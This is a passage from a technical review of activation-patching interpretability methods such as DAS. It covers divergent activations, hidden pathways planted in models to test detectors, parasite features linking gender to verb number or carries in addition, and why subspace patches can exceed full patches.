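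- They ran Boundless DAS, the version that also learns the subspace's size, on a price-comparison task from the paper that introduced it.

They compared the intervened activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Because any two samples differ a little, they subtracted the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three methods produced divergence beyond this baseline, even when the interventions had the expected effect on behavior.

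The autoencoder result is striking because reconstruction isn't meant to change anything. Other experiments probably diverge more, since some multiply a feature's value by up to 15. But divergence alone doesn't make a conclusion wrong, and Grant and colleagues don't suggest it invalidates the studies whose methods they tested.

They formally define the natural range as the activations the model produces for the intended answer. An activation can therefore count as divergent even if the model reaches it on other inputs, and *Parasite Features* points out that this can happen.

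### When divergence is harmless

The simplest harmless case is when a patch moves an activation within the null space of the next layer, which doesn't change that layer's output. Many networks also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so moving a value from −1 to −3 just before a ReLU doesn't change its output either.

Divergence can also be harmless in directions that later layers use. Suppose these layers respond only to the sign of the second coordinate, which is usually 1 when the first coordinate is small and 3 when it is large. Copying the 1 into an activation with a large first coordinate creates a new combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

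Grant and colleagues call a divergence *pernicious* if it undermines the claim the experiment is meant to support. Their main example is a divergence that activates a *hidden pathway*, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention.

Whether a given divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In their talk at ICLR 2026, Grant and colleagues contrasted finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. A hidden pathway is good evidence for the first claim but bad evidence for the second. Harm also depends on the claim's level of detail. If a neuron computes a − b, adding 1 to both a and b changes both terms but leaves the output unchanged. This divergence is harmless for a claim about the output but could mislead us about the terms.

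This is close to the reading of the MLP artefact as two signals that cancel, and Grant and colleagues construct a similar case. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs. With a base activation of (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1, and with a source activation of (3, 3, −1, −1), it is −1. Copying only h₂ from source to base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is −1. The patch reproduces the source's output exactly, although h₃ and h₄, which normally determine that output, have not changed.

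Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, because it would require two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other. This is a good reason not to expect it between individual neurons, but it is less reassuring for DAS, which can choose its own directions and so can find the nearly cancelling pairs described in the previous section.

### A flipped decision through a silent unit

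Hidden pathways can appear without DAS. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a layer receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and computes three hidden units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network chooses class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, with a mean of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The difference, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to a class B activation should turn it into class A.

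| Activation | Value | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

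The intervention flips the decision in both cases, so its success rate is 100%. But in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero for all four natural activations. Unit 3 is nonzero here because the patch pushes the last number to −0.5, while its natural values are 0 and 1. The network normally computes class A with units 1 and 2, and this patch provides no evidence about either of them.

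In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which is also active for one of the natural class A activations. But the patch activates it through an unnatural combination of numbers. The first two numbers contribute exactly 0.5 to unit 1, which only cancels the −0.5, so the leftover 0.5 in the last position makes the unit active. The last position is zero in both natural class A activations.

As a check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class A activations. The score then falls to zero, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the flip. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in both cases the nearest point is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the only point on that line that scores zero. The silent unit is much better evidence of a hidden pathway.

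### Changes that appear only in another context

A patch can also have consequences that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues call these *dormant behavioral changes*, and they extend the same network to give an example. It now has a third class, C, and receives an extra number t from the context. The scores for the three classes are

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 · unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + t − 1

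After the patch in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and t − 0.5 for C. If t is 0, the network breaks the tie between A and B in favor of A, and the patch seems to work as intended. If t is 0.9, the score for C is 0.4 and the network answers C. None of the four natural activations would produce that answer, since C wins for them only when t is above 1.25.

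An experimenter who tested only contexts with a small t would conclude that the patch turns B into A and does nothing else. Ruling out other effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how much divergence their interventions introduce outside the null space and test whether the effects depend on context.

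*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, follows this advice. Its patches changed activations by 1.5–3.6% of their length at an early layer and by 5.3–14.3% at a late one. The late changes were at most 0.6 times the normal spread between prompts. Changes of this size make large divergence unlikely, but a small change in the right direction can be enough to activate a hidden unit. In the ReLU example, a unit became active as soon as a weighted sum rose above zero.

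### Training the search to stay close to natural activations

Nothing in the loss that DAS minimises discourages unnatural activations. The *counterfactual latent loss*, which Grant introduced in earlier work, adds a target for the activation itself. Suppose that a patch should produce an activation with the value u for one variable and w for another. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs that have those values and averages them to get a target h_CL. The loss for a patched activation ĥ is

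L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss is small when the patched activation is close to the target and points in the same direction.

In the three-unit network, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the target is (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is closer. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 matches the target exactly and gives an output of 5. The loss would therefore select this direction, along which the network's activations naturally vary. Selecting it this way avoids activating the second unit and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But the direction includes the first unit, which has no effect on the output, so it doesn't precisely describe how the network computes its answer.

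Grant and colleagues first added this loss to Boundless DAS on the price-comparison task. With a small weight on the new term, divergence fell and interchange intervention accuracy stayed about the same. They then applied the loss only within the learned causal subspaces, using synthetic data. The data had ten classes arranged in a grid along two causal dimensions, plus 16 dimensions of noise.

| Training | Divergence along the causal dimensions | Accuracy |
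|---|---|---|
| DAS with its usual loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss alone | 0.007 | 0.999 |

The second search was trained without the network's output, yet it found a subspace that controlled the output just as well. This is encouraging, because training on the output leads DAS to artefacts. But the data was designed to contain two clean causal dimensions, and the search had labels for both variables.

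They also tested whether lower divergence helps when conditions change. They split eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained the alignment on one group and tested it on the other. The counterfactual latent loss gave higher accuracy than the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group. But these runs used three combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the training methods.

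In practice, the loss needs natural inputs with exactly the right combination of values. The existing dataset for the price task contained few, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them. The average of several natural activations may also be unnatural, as in the ReLU example, where the average for class A is the point with a score of zero. Grant and colleagues also caution that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways but "only reduces the risk surface".

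Another way to keep interventions realistic is to learn what natural activations look like. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind often used to generate images, on a language model's activations. The diffusion model can then move a steered activation back towards the natural range. Like the counterfactual latent loss, this method works on the activation at the patched site and doesn't identify which later components produce the answer.

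### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Methods for finding patches that succeed through a hidden pathway are hard to test, because nobody knows which patches those are in an ordinary language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

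Each pathway unit reads the input of an MLP layer two or four layers after the patched site and computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the layer's input at the last token, u is a fixed direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore zero on every one of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes u·x above b switches it on.

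Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half of them read directions along which activations vary a lot, so a patch could trigger them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half read directions along which activations barely vary, like the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. There were four kinds of pathway:

- *silent* pathways consist of new units that push the model's answer directly;
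- *hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron that has a strong effect on the answer;
- *distributed* pathways drive 64 existing neurons;
- *in-range* pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The first three kinds push at least some individual units outside their natural range. Liu and Chen compared the model's answer with the pathways switched on and off to find out which patches relied on a pathway. They called a patch *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. They called it a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produced the expected answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

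### How often DAS takes the planted route

On the pronoun task, DAS used the planted pathways for most of its successes in every model. The table gives ranges over the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. *Restricted DAS* had to avoid the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most and the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model.

| Model | Pronouns: share of DAS successes dominated by the pathways | Verbs: the same share | Pronouns: success rate of restricted DAS | Pronouns: share of those successes dominated by the pathways |
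|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | almost 100% |

Liu and Chen suggest that DAS used the pathways less on the verb task because the model's own signal is stronger there. DAS also used in-range pathways less, and they accounted for 6–25% of its successes on pronouns.

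The planted pathways were strong. When an activation went past the threshold by one standard deviation of its normal variation, the log odds of the answer changed by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The experiment therefore shows what DAS does when an easy hidden route exists, but not how often ordinary training produces one. It also shows that a high interchange intervention accuracy isn't enough to conclude that DAS found the model's own mechanism, even when the model has one that works.

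A direction that DAS finds through a sound search on the unmodified model can also give misleading results if an experimenter pushes activations too far along it. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned before they added the pathways, and moved activations along them by between 0.2 and 4 times the usual amount. On pronouns, the added pathways dominated 31–77% of the successes.

The restricted searches test for artefacts, because if the excluded directions carry all of the real signal, any remaining success must come from elsewhere. This was mostly true on pronouns. On verbs, restricted DAS succeeded 16–24% of the time in the Pythia models, but the pathways dominated only about 20–51% of those successes, probably because the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

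Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS in GPT-2 Small for pushing later MLP layers away from their natural activity. On pronouns, the share of successes that the pathways dominated fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So DAS could find the model's own mechanism once the penalty discouraged use of the pathways. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on the pathways.

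### Detecting a success that uses the wrong mechanism

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tries to detect hidden pathways by flagging patched activations that are far from natural ones. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely activations vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs. This rule can't distinguish a patch that activates a hidden pathway from one that uses the model's real mechanism, because the latter can also be unusual and have a large effect.

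Liu and Chen tested several distances on successful patches only. They scored each distance by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A likely reason is that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small push, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

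Grant and colleagues proposed a more careful procedure, which isolates the part of a patched activation that nearby natural activations can't account for, adds this part to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. The procedure did well in a small synthetic network, but its scores in the language models tested ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

Liu and Chen's own method, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, looks at what happens after the patched site:

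1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Run the patched model again, but force every one of those neurons to stay within its range for the answer that the patch produced.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on natural prompts.

If the preference survives, the answer didn't depend on any neuron leaving its normal range. For silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. The result for silent pathways is partly guaranteed by the method, because their normal range is zero and so step 2 switches them off. That is nearly the same operation used to define a wrong-mechanism success.

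In-range pathways are a fairer test, and the method did much worse on them, scoring 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models, because no single neuron's activity is unusual. A second version also moves each layer's activity closer to nearby natural examples before applying the limits. It scored 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and 0.85 on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2 Small. Some of the scores are unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the first version's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

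### Do unmodified models show the same signs?

Liu and Chen also applied the first version of their method to models without planted pathways. They counted the successful patches whose effect shrank by more than the size of a typical natural preference when the neurons had to stay in range. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in every model and task.

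Liu and Chen ran restricted DAS on Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction, and the search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples. None of its 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Success outside the main subspace may therefore mean that the model spreads its signal over more directions than the first search found, and is not always a sign of a hidden pathway. This supports a point Wu and colleagues made in their reply.

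Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the one or four directions of greatest variation excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on verbs depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% on pronouns. All of these cases came from patches at the last token, which pushed normally active neurons too far rather than activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the model never uses this route. Later layers can also compensate when an experimenter restricts earlier ones, which would distort the measurement.

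The low rates elsewhere don't rule out patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of such successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution would probably also miss the artefact that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, because it restricts only MLP neurons and that artefact acted through attention. The name mover heads received a familiar kind of signal from an unfamiliar source. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream and never the neurons inside an MLP layer, so their results provide little evidence about how common that kind of artefact is.

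## Can the search join two concepts that the model keeps apart?

A search like DAS can join two concepts that a model keeps apart, and the patch it finds can still score well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues trained patches that made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was "is" or "are". English has no such rule, so we wouldn't expect a competent model to learn one. They call the result a *parasite feature*. It can use a direction that the model regularly uses for something else, whereas the artefact in GPT-2 Small needed a dormant one.

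### A neuron that nothing reads

Their argument starts with a thought experiment about a language model that handles verb number correctly, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". At some layer, one direction influences the number of the verb. They then add a neuron to that layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every input.

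Suppose that singular subjects put the activation at −0.5 along the number direction, plural subjects put it at 0.5, and the model switches from a singular to a plural verb at zero. In (gender, number) coordinates, "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5). Patching from the second sentence into the first, along the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, adds (1, 1). This moves the activation to (0, 0.5), so the model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

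The arithmetic is the same as for a disconnected and a dormant direction, but the number direction isn't dormant. The model uses it in every sentence of this kind, and 0.5 is its usual value for a plural subject.

Real models don't have a neuron built for this purpose, but one probably isn't necessary. A model that correctly predicts "he" or "she" must represent gender, so some direction in its activations will separate masculine subjects from feminine ones.

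### When are two directions independent?

The definition of a parasite feature has two ingredients:

- A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs by some property. Every input with the property lies beyond a positive threshold along the direction, and every input without it lies beyond the matching negative threshold.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. The model gives one kind of output whenever the activation is far enough along the direction, and the other kind whenever it is far enough the opposite way.

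A single direction can be both discriminative, meaning that inputs differ along it, and steering, meaning that moving along it changes the output. For example, singular and plural subjects differ along the number direction, and moving along it changes the verb, so a patch there acts through a pathway the model really uses. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction that is causally independent of it. The map then uses the difference along the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction.

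The phrase "causally independent" is the informal part of the definition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say that independence inside a neural network is hard to define, and offer two conditions that they believe are generally sufficient. *Data-level independence* means that the two directions concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data, so a competent model should process them separately. *Subspace-level independence* means that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, because a model may process two related concepts separately, or may let two directions interact and then cancel the interaction.

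Data-level independence is easy to accept for gender and verb number. It is less useful when we don't know how the model works, because it relies on our judgement of what a competent model should do. It also fails for some of the hypotheses researchers care about most. When we add two numbers, for example, whether we carry a one affects the tens digit of the answer, so only the second condition could show that a model treats them independently.

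### Why a linear map makes this easier than a rotation

DAS normally uses rotations, so a patch measures and changes the activation along the same direction. This limits how much of a difference along one direction it can transfer to another. In the example above, the two sentences differed by 2 along the gender neuron, and the patch moved the number component by 1, the most any rotation could achieve. If singular and plural subjects were at −3 and 3 instead, the same patch would only move the number component from −3 to −2, and the verb would stay singular.

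An invertible linear map can measure along one direction and push along another. The patched activation is then

act_B + (r·(act_A − act_B)) w

where r is the direction it measures, w is the one it pushes along, and the only constraint is r·w = 1. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector of length 1.

For example, suppose g is the gender component, n is the number component, and the new coordinates are g and n − 3g. "The man" has g = −1 and n = −3, so its second coordinate is 0. Swapping in g = 1 from "The woman" while holding n − 3g at 0 changes n to 3, the value for a plural subject. The patch seems to swap only gender, but it also changes number because it holds n − 3g fixed rather than n.

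Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. If the two directions are perpendicular and w is the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction, λ must satisfy

(far + t)/(2m) < λ < gap/spread

Here m is the margin that separates each class from zero along the discriminative direction, and spread is the largest difference within a class. Along the steering direction, t is the threshold at which the output is certain, far is the largest distance of any input from zero, and gap is the smallest distance of any input from a threshold. The left side ensures that a patch between classes always pushes far enough, and the right side ensures that a patch within a class never does. If the gender components lie between 1 and 1.5 for women and between −1.5 and −1 for men, with number still at −3 or 3 and t close to zero, any λ between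 about 1.5 and 6 works.

They prove a similar result for rotations, but the inputs must be much further apart because a rotation can't amplify the difference. The margin m has to exceed far + t, which is true in the example with number at ±0.5 but not in the one with ±3.

The experiments used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations, and much less flexible than the non-linear maps that can fit any algorithm to any model. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. The patch then swaps one of the two resulting coordinates.

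### Making gender control the verb

For the first experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number agreement well. Every subject was singular, but the made-up rule was that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They patched the residual stream at the last token of the subject, trained the patch on 400 pairs of sentences that differed only in the subject, and tested it on 50 new pairs. The training set also included pairs whose subjects had the same gender, for which the patch was supposed to change nothing.

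They measured success with the log odds-ratio, which *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) had used to compare interpretability methods on grammar tasks. This score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of the source's answer over the base's. A score of 0 means the patch leaves the odds unchanged, and a score of 2.3 means it raises them about tenfold.

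The rotation-plus-linear maps had a strong effect in many layers of Pythia-1B, and the strongest in layer 4. Plain rotations also shifted the odds, but less consistently. In two other models, the comparison came out differently:

| Model | Best score with a rotation | Best score with rotation plus linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation alone multiplied the odds by about 12. The researchers leave open whether it did this by finding a parasite feature. But the task has no real rule to find, so any patch that succeeds must connect gender to number in a way the model doesn't.

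Arora and colleagues had already found evidence that rotations can make arbitrary connections. They trained DAS to find single directions that changed the model's next word, then repeated the search with meaningless answers. In the gender task, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". Across 29 tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS averaged 10.74 with the real answers, but only 3.34 after they subtracted its score with the meaningless ones. Directions from linear probes, which are trained without the model's output, lost none of their average score to this subtraction. Much of DAS's advantage thus came from its ability to connect a distinction in the input to whatever output it was trained to produce.

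Another experiment from *Parasite Features* joined topic to sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and predicted whether the overall sentiment was positive or negative. The adjectives should determine the answer, but a patch at layer 22 that transferred whether the subject was food or entertainment scored 3.6 on new sentences, multiplying the odds of the intended answer by about 37. This map was less precise than the hypothesis required, since patching between two subjects of the same type scored about 1.5 when it should have had no effect.

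### Carrying the one

The first experiment's hypothesis, that gender controls verb number, was implausible, so the second experiment used one that researchers had taken seriously. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) suggested that language models might add two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, storing whether there is a one to carry, and using that when adding the tens digits.

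If so, we should be able to patch only the carry. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

DAS with rotations mostly failed to find a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues report that its best accuracy in any layer was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2, which is chance level for the test. They concluded that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

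Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried again on Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. They patched the residual stream at the last token, using 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. Rotation-plus-linear maps succeeded where rotations had failed, and worked best at layer 20. Three further checks suggest that what these maps found is not the missing variable, although it looks like it.

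They first moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had selected and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay in separate parts of the plane, but moving a prompt to either part didn't change its answer, even when they moved a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lay. The answer rose or fell by ten only in regions that contained none of the original prompts. This matches the earlier result that patching both the disconnected and the dormant direction does nothing, while patching their mixture works.

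For genuine number agreement in layer 2 of Pythia-1B, by contrast, singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produced plural ones. The researchers also emphasise that the discriminative and steering directions in the two parasitic cases appear at right angles in these planes. I think the positions of the prompts are better evidence, because a linear map can change the angle between two directions, so they may not have been perpendicular before it.

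For the second check, they trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Each map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying doesn't involve adding 3 or 7, so the maps can't all describe how the model adds. Like the random layer in the GPT-2 experiment, this control shows that we should expect high accuracy whether or not the model uses a carry here.

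Finally, they removed the plane from the activation. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes, so the model hardly needs this plane to add. But the researchers acknowledge that later layers can compensate for missing information. A carry signal spread over many dimensions could also survive the loss of two.

### How different is this from a dormant pathway?

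The model may use gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs, and a parasite feature can still falsely connect the two. This requires neither a disconnected direction nor a dormant one, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the earlier artefact as a special case.

Of their two main experiments, the agreement task illustrates this difference better, because its steering direction could plausibly be the one that plural subjects normally activate. In the addition task, the prompts' activations never reached the parts of the plane where the answer changed, so the steering direction behaved much more like a dormant one, at least on two-digit sums. The definition allows this, since a steering direction need not be active on the inputs under study, but it makes the addition result closer to the artefact that Makelov and colleagues describe, with a linear map that amplifies it.

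### Would the earlier checks catch it?

Removing the null-space part of the patch would expose the parasite in the thought experiment, because nothing reads the extra neuron. It would be much less useful in a real model, where later layers do read gender. We could instead remove everything that doesn't affect the verb. Only the number direction would remain, and the patch would stop working because "The man" and "The woman" don't differ along it. But we would have to know which direction controls the verb, which is usually what the search is meant to find.

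Checks for unnatural activations may also fail. With the coordinates g and n − 3g, patching "The woman" into "The man" gives g = 1 and n = 3, the values we would expect for "The women". The activation is a divergent representation only in that "The man" would never produce it without the patch. Liu and Chen's method keeps later neurons within their normal range for the patched answer, but it would probably miss this activation too, because those neurons are responding to an ordinary plural signal.

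The patch in the other direction is easier to detect. Patching "The man" into "The woman" lowers n from −3 to −9, far outside the normal range. The verb stays singular, as the made-up rule predicts, so the experimenter would count this as a success. A check for divergence should therefore include patches that leave the answer unchanged. In the addition experiment, distances within the learned plane would probably also have shown a warning sign, because the successful patches had to leave the region where the prompts lay.

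### Is the hypothesis to blame?

A defender of causal abstraction could reply that these experiments test bad hypotheses on narrow data. This reply is strong for the agreement task. Under the made-up rule, the model would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". It actually continues with "is", which shows that the hypothesis is wrong without any patching.

This would be enough to reject it under a strict version of the theory. Patching an input with itself changes nothing, so the algorithm and the model must also agree on ordinary inputs. The proof that a suitable linear map exists assumes they do, so it doesn't fully cover the agreement task. The log odds-ratio doesn't reveal the problem because it measures how far a patch shifts the odds, not whether the model gave the predicted answer before the patch. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept part of this criticism, and describe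 such a feature as "benign" because no researcher would propose it.

This objection does not undermine the addition experiment. The model gets every sum right, as does carrying the one, so they agree on all unpatched inputs. Carrying the one is also a sensible hypothesis that other researchers had proposed independently.

The complaint about narrow data is more serious here. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the best way to decide which alignment maps to allow is by how they bear on generalization and prediction. On that view, a map that works only on the inputs used to find it explains little. Only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers exist, so most sums in the test set had probably also appeared in training, paired with other sums. A real carry variable should also work in differently worded questions and in longer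 sums, but nobody has tested whether this map does.

A wider range of inputs would make parasite features harder to find. In the condition for λ, adding inputs can only increase the spread within a class and the largest distance along the steering direction, and can only reduce the margin and the gap, so the allowed range for λ shrinks or stays the same. Some of that range may remain, because a model may separate two classes cleanly across very varied inputs without using the distinction for the task. Broader tests are a good defence, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the model itself connects the two concepts.

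Accepting the reply also means conceding the main point, that high intervention accuracy on the original task isn't enough to show that the model implements the algorithm. We would still have to judge whether the hypothesis is plausible and whether the map generalises.

These results don't rule out a real carry signal in Llama. The model might have used the carry before layer 20, leaving only a trace at that layer, or might represent it in a form that this search couldn't find. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that language models track a continuous "carry potential" instead of a yes-or-no variable. Ones digits that add up to 9 would then be close to the point of carrying, and ones digits that add up to 1 would be far from it, though neither sum needs a carry. A patch that treats these two sums as identical would capture such a signal poorly, even if the model used it for every sum.

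## Why can a learned part of a state change the output more than the whole state?

Patching a learned part of an activation can change the output more than patching the whole activation if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. A full patch transfers both parts, while a subspace patch transfers only the learned part. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that this can happen and showed that the usual training objective of DAS selects such parts. Most of the concepts they studied are ones the models use, unlike the made-up rules used to produce parasite features, so the question is how much of a patch's effect we can credit to the model.

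DAS scored higher than the full patch on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks from Arora and colleagues, averaging 10.74 in Pythia-1B against 4.23. In one task, where a comma early in the sentence determines whether the next word should be "was" or "for", DAS scored 22.09 and the full patch 3.20. The scores are logarithms, so in that task DAS typically multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 4 billion, and the full patch by about 25. Across the nine model sizes, the median ratio of the DAS score to the full-patch score was between 2.1 and 3.1.

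The other example is a sentiment direction from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). Patching this direction alone scored 109.8%, on a scale where the full patch scores 100%. It is odd that the full patch has less effect, since it replaces everything the subspace patch replaces and more.

### The effects of the parts add up

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and let Δ = act_A − act_B be the difference between the two activations. Let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation, which tells us how strongly z responds to movement in each direction. If we ignore curvature, moving the activation by a vector m changes z by w·m. The two kinds of patch therefore have these effects:

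- full patch: w·Δ
- patch along a direction d of length 1: (d·Δ)(w·d)

If we split the whole space into perpendicular directions and patch each one separately, the movements add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of the full patch. If one direction has a larger effect than the full patch, the effects of the others must add up to a negative number.

We can also work out the largest effect that a single direction can have. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them, at an angle φ from Δ. The effect of patching along d is

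|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½ |w||Δ| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest when φ = θ/2, so the best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Its effect is

½ (|w||Δ| + w·Δ)

Suppose the output is linear in the state, with weight vector w, and the full patch changes the state by Δ. The largest effect from patching a single direction exceeds the effect of the full patch unless w and Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the full patch, which is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees.

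At 90 degrees, the full patch has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. This is the original artefact, in which the inputs differ along a disconnected direction and the output responds to a dormant one. The same geometry therefore produces an effect where the full patch has none and exaggerates the effect where the full patch works.

### The largest effect in the three-unit network

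The three-unit network is linear, so the formula is exact. For inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4), and the vector of output weights, w, is (0, 2, 1). Their dot product is 4, and the product of their lengths is √32 · √5, or about 12.65. The largest effect of a single direction is therefore ½(12.65 + 4), or about 8.32. The direction with this effect is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71).

| What the patch transfers | Change in the hidden units | Change in the output |
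|---|---|---|
| Everything | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| The best direction | (2.00, 2.53, 3.26) | 8.32 |
| Everything except the best direction | (2.00, −2.53, 0.74) | −4.32 |

The second unit is zero on every natural input, so a full patch doesn't change it. Patching the best direction raises it by 2.53, which adds 5.06 to the output. Patching everything else lowers it by the same amount. The −4.32 therefore appears because we split the full patch into two parts that each change this unit, not because the network contains an opposing signal.

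Comparing effect sizes doesn't reveal every artefact, though. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by exactly 4, the same as the full patch.

### One direction for many pairs

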